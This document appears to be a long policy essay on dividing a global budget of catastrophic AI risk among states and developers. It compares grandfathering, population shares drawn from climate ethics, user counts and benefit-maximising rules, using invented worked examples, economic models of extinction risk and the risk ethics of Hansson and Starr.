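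Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", but let the company lower those safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, drops the commitment to keep risks below an acceptable absolute level regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The forum post *responsible scaling policy v3*, by someone who had pushed for the change, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones.

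GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another reason for the change. Under the old policy, reaching a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Any fixed ceiling would create the same incentive if companies assessed for themselves whether they had reached it.

Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A single careless close competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both promises, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

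These situations may soon arise. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on the future models it expected. The policy uses that threshold to define a highly capable model.

Under a binding risk budget, if D used 40 units, the regulator would penalise D and would have to cut A, B and C to 20 units each until D complied, to keep the total at 100. That would be hard on A, B and C, but relaxing their limits would expose everyone else to more risk than the budget allows.

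### The same wait for a leader and a challenger

Identical rules can also burden companies unequally. Amodei's November proposal includes a 60 to 90 day wait before a new model may be used to improve later ones. The wait would cover only significantly more capable frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait for each of its own models that advances the frontier. It is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

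The effect on the whole field seems modest, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to approaching a canyon in fog at 85 km/h instead of 90.

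Neither estimate shows which companies would lose most, but simple arithmetic suggests that a wait restricts companies more if they produce new models more often. The table gives the share of time between models when a company could not use its newest model for this research.

| Time between new models | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 12% | 50% | 75% |
| 365 days | 4% | 16% | 25% |

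If leaders produce new models more often than challengers, they lose more research time to the wait. They may also lose some of their lead if the wait covers only a company's own researchers. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes these internal-only waits from ones that also cover outside users. Under an internal-only wait, D might buy access to A's newest model and use it for research before A could, unless A's terms of service prevented this.

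Other arguments suggest that challengers would lose more. A can sell its new model during the wait, while D may have built its model mainly to help with research. According to an argument about delayed releases that Willison (2026) posted in June, developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Amodei's wait leaves those months of sales intact, which helps the company with the most customers. A also has more chips for running experiments on its older model. Parrack (2026) similarly argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US may lose little by slowing down, because its real advantage over China is having about nine times the computing power.

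These arguments are untested, because no company has yet worked under a 60-day wait. The closest evidence is Anthropic's share price, which rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei published the plan, according to the Reuters report that Parekh cites. Investors may have thought that a 14-day wait would cost little, or that a law would hurt rivals more. One morning's trading doesn't show which explanation is right, and it is weak evidence about the effects of a wait several times as long.

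The definition of a "significantly" more capable model probably matters more than the number of days. If it means more capable than the same company's previous model, A and D both have to wait, which is easier for A. If it means more capable than the best model in the industry, the burden falls almost entirely on A. Anthropic's own 14-day rule is closer to the second definition, since it covers only models that advance the frontier. A law passed only in State X would bind A and B under either definition but leave C and D free to continue.

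## Should shares follow population or number of users?

If every company gets an equal share, State X gets twice as much as State Z. Dividing the budget by population reverses this result. State i's share is then (pᵢ / P) × B, where pᵢ is the state's population, P is the world's population, and B is the budget.

| State | Units its developers want | Share by population | Share under grandfathering |
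|---|---|---|---|
| X | 160 | 5 | 83.3 |
| Y | 30 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Z | 10 | 77.5 | 0 |

If shares followed population, X's two developers, which together used to run 150 units, would have to share 5. Z would hold nearly eight times what D asked for. With real populations, the United States would receive about 4 percent of the budget, China 17 percent and India 18 percent.

### The argument from the atmosphere

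The case for equal shares per person comes from climate ethics. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, published estimates of each country's responsibility for greenhouse gases. Oceans and forests absorb part of what people emit, and the institute credited this absorption to countries in proportion to their emissions, so the largest polluters got the most credit. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, two Indian environmentalists, objected in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991) that the oceans and the air belong to everyone. They allocated the absorption by population instead, and found that India was emitting less than its share. They also thought it wrong to treat methane from a poor farmer's rice field like carbon dioxide from a rich person's car.

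The philosopher Peter Singer made a similar argument in *One World* (2002). He imagined a village where everyone pours waste down a giant sink, which causes no trouble until the sink starts to back up. Nobody built or owns the sink, so the households that have used it most cannot claim a larger share of the remaining capacity. Each person should get an equal share unless there is a good reason to divide it differently. Singer proposed basing each country's share on a projection of its future population, fixed in advance, to avoid rewarding governments for population growth.

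The argument assumes that the resource is useful, that nobody made it, that nobody gained a right to it by using it first, and that people count equally. Bovens disputes the third assumption in his Lockean defence of grandfathering. For AI, it is less obvious that there is a resource at all.

### Equal permission or an equal veto

People want a share of a carbon budget because they need heat, transport and work, but few want a share of catastrophic risk. Each unit of AI risk endangers everyone, whoever holds it, and the holder wants it only for the revenue and models that AI development brings. Someone offered an equal share might reasonably ask for less danger instead.

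Equal exposure gives each person an equal complaint against the risk. That seems to support an equal say in whether anyone may impose the risk, rather than an equal right to impose it. Taken strictly, an equal say would let any one of 8 billion people veto all frontier work. No society gives each member a veto over activities that put others at risk, including driving.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a way around this problem in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argued that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone benefits from roads. Frontier AI would pass this test only if the people of Z got enough in return, and units of risk are one of several things the world could give them.

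Equal permission also suits driving better than AI development because most adults can use a driving licence. One person's share of a 100-unit budget is about a one in 80 trillion chance of catastrophe a year, which is useful only if a government pools it with others or a developer buys it. Even a pooled share may be too small, since a state of 50 million people would hold 0.6 units and frontier work may carry a minimum risk of 20 units.

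Population shares can still work as a limited veto. Suppose Z lets D use 10 units and refuses to sell the other 67.5, so the world's total risk falls to 32.5 units. A poor country that leaves emission rights unused gives up growth or money. Z also gives up money, but its people and everyone else become safer. Population shares therefore give the state with most of the people at risk most of the say over how much of the ceiling is used. A population-weighted vote on the ceiling would do this more directly. Whether shares or votes are easier to obtain is a political question, and X would probably resist both.

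### Moving towards equal shares

Aubrey Meyer, who co-founded the Global Commons Institute in 1990, proposed a timetable for applying the principle. In the institute's *Contraction & Convergence*, "contraction" means that total emissions fall along an agreed path to a safe level. "Convergence" means that national entitlements move in a straight line from their present size to equal amounts per person by an agreed date. The institute suggested a date between 2020 and 2050, with population figures taken from a fixed base year, and wanted countries to be allowed to trade their entitlements.

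A simpler formula mixes the starting point with the end point. Adapted from Raupach and Davis (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, it is

sᵢ = [(1 − w) × rᵢ/R + w × pᵢ/P] × B

where rᵢ is the state's past risk, R is everyone's past risk and w is a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 gives grandfathering and a weight of 1 gives shares by population. Raupach and Davis applied one weight to a fixed stock of carbon that the world can use only once. Because a risk budget resets every year, the weight can rise from year to year, which is convergence. This is how a ten-year schedule would look in the worked case:

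| Year | w | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 67.7 | 16.8 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 44.2 | 17.1 | 38.8 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 20.7 | 17.3 | 62.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 17.5 | 77.5 |

Y's share hardly changes because its fraction of past risk is close to its fraction of the world's population. A state in that position has little at stake in the choice of w and might make a good broker between the other two.

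Raupach and Davis favoured a blend because either extreme would be prohibitive for some regions. They calculated how fast emissions would have to fall for an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C. If shares followed population, North America's emissions would have to fall by more than 15 percent a year and Africa's by 1.4 percent. Grandfathering would leave developing countries little room for growth. With w at 0.5, North America's required rate would be only about 30 percent higher than under grandfathering, and Africa's would be about 70 percent lower.

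The halfway point is harsher for an AI leader such as X, which would have to cut its risk by 71 percent, compared with 44 percent under grandfathering. Z would receive almost four times what D, its only developer, wants. A much smaller weight, about 0.13, would give Z the 10 units D requests and leave X with 73.2 and Y with 16.8. The compromise therefore requires much smaller cuts if the aim is to let D operate than if it is to treat people as equals.

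Speed matters more for AI than for carbon, because frontier AI can change greatly in two years. On the ten-year schedule, Z would hold three-quarters of the budget only at the end, when X's developers might already have a lead that no later share could undo. Over the ten years, X would average 44.2 units a year, the same as under a permanent half-and-half blend. The Global Commons Institute responded to complaints about historical emissions by proposing that shares converge faster than the total contracts. An AI version would probably need convergence within a few years to help Z much, and on a three-year schedule X would lose 26 units every year.

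### Need, money and the governments in between

A rule based on population counts everyone equally, even though a clinic without a doctor may gain more from a capable model than a well-staffed office does. Caney objects to dividing emissions without considering what else people have, and his objection applies here too. Raupach and Davis showed how to add national income to their formula, but that would not meet his objection, because richer countries would get larger shares. The results differed only moderately from those based on emissions, since rich countries also emit more.

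Greenhouse Development Rights, another climate proposal, does take need into account. According to a World Bank summary reprinted by the Global Commons Institute, the proposal holds that people struggling against poverty should not have to spend their limited resources on averting climate change. It divides the burden of cutting emissions rather than the right to emit. Each country's burden depends on its people's income and emissions above a "development threshold", set at about $7,500 a year. The calculation uses individual incomes, so only people above the threshold add to a country's burden, whether the country is rich or poor.

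An AI version would start from what each state's developers would do without a limit, then subtract that state's part of the cut. In the worked case, developers want 200 units, so 100 must be cut. Suppose X's people account for 90 percent of the income and past risk above the threshold, Y's for 8 percent and Z's for 2 percent. X would get 70 units, Y 22 and Z 8. That is about a tenth of Z's share by population, even though the framework is designed to protect the poor. The framework is much tougher on rich countries in climate policy, because nearly all emissions have to stop. A rich country's part of the cut can exceed its own emissions, in which case it would have to pay for cuts elsewhere. When only half of the requested units must be cut, starting from requests favours whoever asks for the most and gives everyone a reason to ask for more.

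Z receives its 77.5 units on behalf of its people, but its government would hold them. At the earlier price of $120 million a unit, the government could sell the 67.5 units that D does not need for $8.1 billion a year. It might spend the money on hospitals or on its own security forces. Under the argument from equal persons, the government is entitled to that money only as its people's agent, and some governments serve their people poorly.

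One remedy is to bypass governments. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) studied a proposed Global Climate Scheme, which would cap the world's carbon emissions, auction the permits to companies and pay the proceeds to people in equal amounts. An earlier version of the study, *International Attitudes Toward Global Policies* (2023), estimated the payment at about $30 a month for everyone over 15, enough to lift the 700 million poorest people out of extreme poverty.

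A risk auction might raise far less. If all 100 units sold for $120 million each, each person would receive $1.50 a year. To pay everyone $30 a month, each unit would have to sell for about $29 billion. The $120 million price is invented, and real bids could be much higher if the right to run a frontier model became very scarce. Unless bids were much higher, equal payments would do little for Z's people, and the main value of Z's share would be the power to refuse to sell it.

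### Would the leading states agree?

X would go from 150 units to 5, and then have to buy units from a state that could refuse to sell them. Governments have long had the chance to adopt a similar rule for carbon and have not done so. India introduced contraction and convergence into the climate negotiations in 1995, and a group of African countries formally proposed it in 1997, according to the Global Commons Institute. American negotiators remarked that year that it contained elements of a future agreement. In 2008 the leaders of eight South Asian countries declared that every person must have an equal share of the atmosphere. Equal shares thus had support from states that stood to gain and polite remarks from some that stood to lose, but the 2015 Paris Agreement left each government to choose its own target.

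Voters in rich countries seem more willing than their governments to accept shares in proportion to population. Fabre and colleagues used a 2021 survey that asked 40,680 people in 20 high- and middle-income countries how the world should divide a carbon budget among countries. Excluding people who were indifferent, at least 84 percent in every country supported shares in proportion to population. Grandfathering, which bases shares on past emissions, was the least popular rule everywhere the survey asked about it.

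Respondents rated each rule separately, though, so they could approve of rules that contradict each other. Grandfathering also won support from 54 percent of non-indifferent respondents in the high-income countries and 69 percent in the middle-income ones. The figures therefore show which rule people liked best but don't measure how many would insist on it. The middle-income samples also represented only people with internet access, as the 2023 version explains, and these people tend to be younger, more urban and better educated.

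Support was lower for a global carbon tax that would pay everyone a basic income than for tradable equal shares, although the two would have much the same effect on who gains and who loses. Fabre and colleagues suggest this was partly because the question about the tax stated the amounts of money involved. In 2023 they surveyed another 8,000 people, in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, and told them what the Global Climate Scheme would cost a typical person in their country. It still had the support of 54 percent in the United States and 76 percent across the four European countries.

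To check whether people's support was sincere, the surveys asked whether they would sign a petition, with the result going to the office of their head of state or government. American support did not change significantly, and European support fell by 7 percentage points to 69 percent. An experiment that let people express support without revealing their individual answers found no sign that they had exaggerated their support.

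Voters may also care little whether every country joins. Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, surveyed 12,001 people in 11 such countries. Sixty-eight percent accepted a carbon market with equal rights per person when its members produced 72 percent of the world's emissions, and 65 percent accepted it when its members produced only 33 percent. But few respondents mentioned global inequality unprompted, and Fabre suggests that this low priority may help explain why politicians seldom discuss such schemes. In the earlier study, a fictitious media campaign against the Global Climate Scheme reduced support by 11 points.

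None of these surveys asked about AI. People may find equal rights to emit natural because everyone needs some energy. They might find equal rights to risk a catastrophe absurd, or might prefer a lower ceiling on risk. An American who would pay more for petrol to help the poor might still refuse to give up a military lead to China. The results show that equal shares appeal to many people who would lose money by them, but they are weak evidence of support for an AI risk budget, in which the losers would also fear for their security.

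### Counting users instead

X could answer that people abroad also depend on its developers, and that its 5 units don't account for them. If shares followed number of users, a developer would receive (uᵢ / U) × B, where uᵢ is its number of users and U is the total for all developers. Developer A would receive 50 units, developer B 30, developer C 17.5 and developer D 2.5.

Those figures are very close to the grandfathered shares of 50, 33.3, 16.7 and zero, because in this case the developers with the most users also created the most risk. X's developers would hold 80 units, so counting users preserves nearly all of X's lead. D would receive a quarter of the units it wants, and could get more only by winning users from developers that have far more units to serve them with.

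Allocating by number of users has one advantage over grandfathering, because an incumbent that loses users also loses units if the regulator recomputes shares each year. A regulator could also credit users to the states where they live instead of to the developers. Developer A's customers in state Z would then add to Z's share, and shares would move closer to those based on population as more people came online.

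Nobody yet counts users in a way that could support either version. OpenAI announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in total. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to the trade publication PPC Land. As reported, these numbers would divide a budget between the two companies 55 to 45. But someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user every month and as a weekly user only in some weeks. If half of Gemini's monthly users opened it in a typical week, the division by weekly users would be 71 to 29. That would shift 16 units from Alphabet to OpenAI, more than D's entire request.

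Companies would also have a strong reason to stretch the definition of a user. A might count everyone who sees an automatic AI answer in a search engine. If that added 2 billion people to A's total, its share would rise from 50 units to 75, and D's would fall to 1.25. Fake accounts and people with several real accounts would also inflate the totals. A regulator could require verified identities, which would reduce privacy somewhat, but it would still have to decide how to count a hospital that buys one subscription for 10,000 staff, or one person who runs a thousand AI agents.

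A more serious problem is that user numbers are a poor measure of danger. A company can train and run a very capable model internally without selling it to anyone. Under this rule it would have no share, and could get one only by releasing the model widely, perhaps before its safety staff had finished testing it. A cautious developer that limited a risky product to a few vetted customers would lose part of its share to a rival that gave the same product away.

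The rule also leaves out most of the people at risk. The four developers have 2 billion users in total, so at least 6 billion people are not counted. Many are children or have no internet connection. Others may avoid AI because they think it is dangerous, and the rule would give their part of the budget to the companies they are avoiding. Even if users accept some risk in exchange for a service, they cannot accept it for other people.

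## Should the risk go to the uses with the greatest benefit?

Counting users is a rough way to estimate how much good AI does. A regulator could instead try to measure the benefit itself and give units of risk to the uses where they achieve most. The rule is to maximise total benefit while keeping total risk within the budget. If xᵢ is the risk that use i may create and bᵢ(xᵢ) is the benefit it then yields, the regulator chooses the amounts that make

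Σ bᵢ(xᵢ) as large as possible, subject to Σ xᵢ ≤ B

Suppose the last unit given to coding agents yields a benefit of 2 and the last unit given to tutoring yields 5. Moving one unit from coding to tutoring would raise the total by about 3, so the regulator should move it. At the best division, no such move helps, because the last unit yields the same benefit λ in every funded use:

bᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ

When a risk budget is divided to maximize total benefit, λ is the benefit that one more unit of budget would add. A use gets no risk if its first unit would yield less than λ. The last unit a use receives can yield more than λ only if that use already has all the risk it needs.

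When returns diminish, the most valuable use should not receive the whole risk budget. If x units of risk yield a benefit of 20√x in one use and 10√x in another, the best division of 100 units is 80 to the first and 20 to the second, where the last unit adds about 1.1 in each.

### Five uses and 100 units

In this invented case, benefit could stand for billions of dollars a year or any other common measure.

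| Use | Benefit | Risk (units) | Benefit per unit | Units if uses can shrink | Units if all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | 60 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Tutoring | 30 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Coding agents | 200 | 50 | 4 | 50 | 50 |
| Automated AI research | 150 | 75 | 2 | 35 | 0 |
| Open release of a model | 90 | 60 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 530 | 200 | | 100 | 65 |

If each use can run at a smaller scale with proportionally less benefit, the budget covers the top three and 35 units of AI research, for a total benefit of 360. If each use must receive all its units or none, the best combination that fits the budget is the top three, for a total benefit of 290, with 35 units unused.

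A simple ranking is also unreliable when each use must be approved in full or not at all. With a budget of 50 units, a regulator who worked down the list would approve drug discovery and tutoring, for a total benefit of 90, and have too little left for any other use. Approving only coding agents would have produced a benefit of 200.

Leaving 35 units of risk unused makes everyone safer, but the rule assigns no value to keeping risk below the ceiling. It would therefore allocate all 35 units to an advertising tool with a benefit of 1. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a minimum benefit per unit of risk.

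The rule ignores past activity, so it can be harsh on incumbents. Suppose D wants its 10 units for drug discovery and B wants its 60 for open release. A wants 75 for AI research and 25 for coding agents, while C wants 25 for coding agents and 5 for tutoring. If uses can be scaled down, A gets 60 units, B none, C 30 and D 10. B, the second-largest incumbent, has to stop, while the newcomer receives its whole request.

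### When one model serves every use

The same frontier model may tutor children, write software and suggest drug molecules. Much of the danger comes from having the model at all, because someone may steal it or its developer may lose control of it. This makes it hard to assign each use its own risk, as the table does.

Suppose a model creates 60 units of risk however people use it. Drug discovery adds 2 units, tutoring 1 and coding agents 10. Together the three uses produce 290 units of benefit, 30 of them from tutoring, for 73 units of risk. Tutoring's benefit per unit of risk depends on how the regulator divides the shared 60 units. If the regulator divides them equally, tutoring is assigned 21 units of risk in total and yields 1.4 units of benefit per unit of risk, the worst of the three. If the regulator divides them in proportion to benefit, tutoring is assigned about 7 units and yields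 4.2, ahead of coding agents. Neither ratio helps the regulator decide whether to allow tutoring, because once the model exists, banning tutoring would lose 30 units of benefit and remove only 1 unit of risk.

The regulator therefore has to judge the model as a whole, and then ask only whether each use justifies the risk it adds. This rewards developers for bundling uses together, since one that wanted a model for AI research could attach a cancer programme to its application and count the programme's benefit towards the shared 60 units. The regulator could then ask whether a model trained only for biology could do the cancer work at less risk.

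Shared risk also entrenches incumbents. If A already runs a general model, it can add tutoring, with a benefit of 30, for one more unit of risk. D would need 61 units to offer the same tutoring with its own model, a benefit of about 0.5 per unit. Under a rule based only on benefit per unit, A would always receive the allocation.

### How much danger a benefit can justify

The American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), used the risks people already tolerate to estimate how much danger they will accept for a benefit. He compared accident records with estimates of the benefit from activities such as driving, flying and using electric power. He suggested that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk. He also suggested that people accept about 1,000 times more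 risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reran the analysis on Starr's data and could not reproduce his finding that risk rises with the cube of benefit. Once they subtracted basic pay from miners' wages, risk rose roughly linearly with the remainder. The best fit was a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones, the latter based on three data points. The benefit estimates were just as uncertain. Starr's method valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, while another reasonable method gave about $100. A tenfold error like that would cut drug discovery's benefit from 60 to 6 and move it from the top of the table to the bottom.

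Starr's approach is especially weak for catastrophes. He thought society had reached acceptable balances between risk and benefit through trial, error and correction, but nobody can correct an error that kills everyone.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value people place on staying alive. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year and brings a yearly chance of human extinction. In his model, society should keep using the AI as long as

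value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption ≤ growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption. If the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, the right-hand side is 10, which is more than six, so society should continue. At 2 percent, it falls to 5, and society should stop at once.

As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life matters more, so eventually even a 1 percent annual risk becomes too high. When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, where it does so slowly, society runs the AI for 40 years, with consumption rising 55-fold and a total chance of extinction of one in three. Under a somewhat more cautious assumption (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), society stops after four and a half years, with consumption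 up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

Jones also considers a single gamble. Under the more cautious assumption, 10 percent growth justifies up to a 4.9 percent chance of extinction, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1 percent. But if AI also halves death rates, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the acceptable chance rises to 29 percent, because longer life loses its value more slowly than extra consumption does. This implies that a unit of risk used to extend lives may be worth far more than one used to make rich people richer.

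Jones's thresholds are far above the ceiling in the worked case. In Jones's model, growth of 10 percent would initially justify an extinction risk of about 1.7 percent a year, or 17,000 units. This result is a weak argument for raising the ceiling, because the model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the death of 10 percent of the population, though Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse.

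In a later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI will go ahead and calculates how much the world should spend to make it safer. In his baseline, the chance of extinction is 1 percent over about a decade, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's economic output would remove half of the removable risk. He values an American life at $10 million and gives future generations no weight. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1 percent, although in a third of them it was zero.

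Spending nothing on safety is best when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. In Jones's baseline, a risk of 0.1 percent over the decade is small enough to justify spending nothing, and a world limited to 100 units a year would run almost exactly that risk. His results therefore support heavy spending to bring risk down to the limit more than they support further spending after that. A budget adds a reason for further spending that he does not model, because each unit of risk that safety work removes from one use becomes available for another. This is also a reason to reward developers who lower their risk.

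The economist Li Gan reverses the benefit rule by fixing how much benefit people may lose and minimising the danger. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models one AI lab that uses 50 percent of its computing power to make models more capable, 45 percent to serve customers and 5 percent for safety research. A regulator who wants more safety research must take computing power from customers or from capability research. Gan compares how much each choice reduces hazard (the monthly chance of catastrophe, added up over the period) per unit of customer service lost.

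Taking computing from customers immediately reduces their services. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but delays better models and the date when the lab can turn its research computing over to customers. If customers can use all of that research computing, taking computing from customers removes 0.084 of hazard per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 for taking it from research. If they can use none of it, taking computing from research removes 0.111 per unit, and some of the computing should come from research.

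In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent when customers give up 11.5 percent of their services over 18 months and the lab does more of the safety work early. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan does not present it as an estimate. The model also assumes that the regulator can tell safety research from capability research, and that the danger ends once AI reaches a certain level. Even 51 percent is thousands of times the ceiling in the worked case. The comparison is still useful for a benefit rule because it shows that the value of AI research depends on what happens to the lab's chips afterwards. A regulator would have to forecast that before settling on a figure like the table's 150.

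### Who gains and who is exposed

A benefit rule compares total gains with total risk, regardless of who receives the gains or bears the risk. Suppose people in X receive 240 of the 360 units of benefit, while people in Y and people in Z each receive 60 in total. The benefit per billion people is then 600 units in X, 43 in Y and about 10 in Z, although a global catastrophe threatens all of them.

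Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, uses a polluting factory to illustrate the same problem. The country's total gain from the factory may exceed the total harm to health, yet the neighbours bear all the harm and receive only a small part of the gain. He also points out that standard risk analysis can justify rich people endangering a poor person without her consent if they gain enough. This is inconsistent with mainstream economics, in which a poor person's greater gain does not by itself justify a government taking a rich person's money without consent.

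Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, tests five conditions for exposing a person to risk, the last of which is his requirement of an equitable system that benefits her. He first considers requiring that the benefit outweigh the risk, but rejects this because the benefit may go to someone else. Requiring a greater benefit for the exposed person herself would forbid most driving, since a stranger's car trip does nothing for her. Letting people exchange the same risk would permit driving, because each driver accepts the risk from the others, but it is still too narrow because it doesn't cover someone who lives near one factory and uses the products of another.

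Hansson therefore asks whether the whole system of risks a person faces leaves her better off. But a society could pass this test while one class did all the dangerous work and lived only slightly better than it would outside society, so he also requires the system to be equitable. In the example, people in Z might gain a little on balance, but people in X gain about 60 times as much each for the same exposure. The division would probably fail the equity requirement even if it left everyone better off.

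Supporters of the benefit rule could reply that gains and losses even out over many decisions, so nearly everyone does better in the long run. Hansson accepts a version of this argument for car safety, where accidents are numerous enough that rules minimising expected deaths reliably save lives. He argues that it fails for the most extreme events, such as nuclear war, because no number of other decisions can offset the losses.

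### Paying people for the risk

Another reply is that those who gain can compensate those who don't. Labour markets already do this in a limited way. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* cites studies in which American workers earned about $61 a year more for facing an accident risk of 1 in 100,000, which implies a value of $6.1 million per life.

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a budget of 100 units gives each person a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from it each year. At the workers' rate, each person should receive $610 a year, or $4.9 trillion for the whole world. The risk auction described earlier would pay each person only $1.50. If the catastrophe would instead kill a million people at random, each person's yearly risk is about 1 in 80 million, and each should receive 8 cents at the same rate. Developers could easily afford to compensate people for the risk of the smaller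 catastrophe, but not for the risk of extinction.

Even $610 may be too low, because the workers chose their jobs, while people in Z did not choose to live with frontier AI. Poor people also tend to accept less money for a given danger, so a scheme that paid each person the amount they would accept would pay people in Z the least. Mark Geistfeld, a professor of law, argues in the New York University Law Review that when people have not consented to a risk, their safety deserves more weight than the ordinary economic interests of those imposing it. If he is right, X's willingness to pay is not enough to decide the question.

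Compensation after the event is impossible if nobody survives to pay or receive it. Payment in advance reaches people while they can spend it, but it cannot insure against extinction. A miner who dies at work leaves money to a family, whereas extinction would kill the family too, and future generations would never exist to receive anything. Advance payments can still give Z a fairer share of the gains from AI, which brings the system closer to Hansson's condition.

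### Who estimates the benefit

The benefit rule gives every developer a reason to exaggerate its benefits. B's open release has a true benefit of 90, or 1.5 per unit. If B persuades the regulator that the benefit is 150, open release appears to yield 2.5 per unit and ranks above AI research. B then takes the 35 units that would have gone to A. The world gets a benefit of 52.5 from those units instead of 70, while B gains units worth $4.2 billion a year at the earlier price.

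Developers also know more about their products than the regulator does, and the largest benefits may be years away. A company that promises to cure a disease within ten years can collect units for most of the decade before anyone can show it was wrong. The regulator could grant units for a year at a time and reduce a company's later shares if its promised benefits failed to appear. That would discourage exaggeration but also favour products with quick, visible results over slow medical research.

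An auction discourages exaggeration because a developer has to pay for what it claims a unit is worth. But bids measure expected profit rather than public benefit. A might pay more than a use is worth to the public just to keep units away from D. An open release by B might help millions of people but earn B nothing.

Independent estimates would be better, but they are hard to get when one state hosts most of the industry. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or make the decision, then looking for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. Officials in X would decide and benefit, while most people in Z would only be exposed. Giving Z's representatives a say in the estimates would help correct this. Hansson also thinks experts should establish facts and options and leave the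 decisions to politics, since no technical method can determine how many hours of tutoring equal a new medicine.

### Rich markets or medical need

Measuring benefit by what customers will pay treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, so it gives the most weight to the people with the most money. A software company in X might pay more for a coding agent than a hospital in Z could pay for a tool that saves lives.

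Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to benefits that reach poorer people. Under logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. Suppose coding agents mainly help people with ten times the income of those who benefit from the other uses. The agents' benefit of 200 then counts as 20, or 0.4 per unit, and they drop from third place to last. The budget now covers drug discovery, tutoring, all 75 units of AI research and 10 units of open release.

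That change would raise X's share from 60 units to 85, because A conducts the AI research and B wants the open release. Weighting benefits towards poor people can therefore give more of the budget to developers in a rich state. The same weighting would also lower the ranking of AI research if its gains went mainly to rich people, and a regulator would have to guess who will benefit from future discoveries.

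Medical need is easier to protect directly, because drug discovery takes only 10 units in the table and a regulator could set those aside before comparing the other uses. Jones's finding that longer life justifies much more risk than extra consumption supports this priority, provided the drugs reach people who would otherwise die early. But if the drugs can be discovered only with A's general model, reserving 10 units for medicine also means accepting the model's shared risk.

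## Can developers earn larger shares by demonstrating safety?

Everyone in the worked case has reason to want safer AI, even if they disagree about AI's benefits. Giving safer developers larger shares would reward safety, which is the purpose of a risk budget. The effect depends heavily on the form of the reward.

The simplest approach is to let a developer proceed once it has shown adequate safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. Governments have also started to intervene before wide release. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. But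 such permission, like a fixed ceiling for each developer, doesn't limit the total risk across developers.

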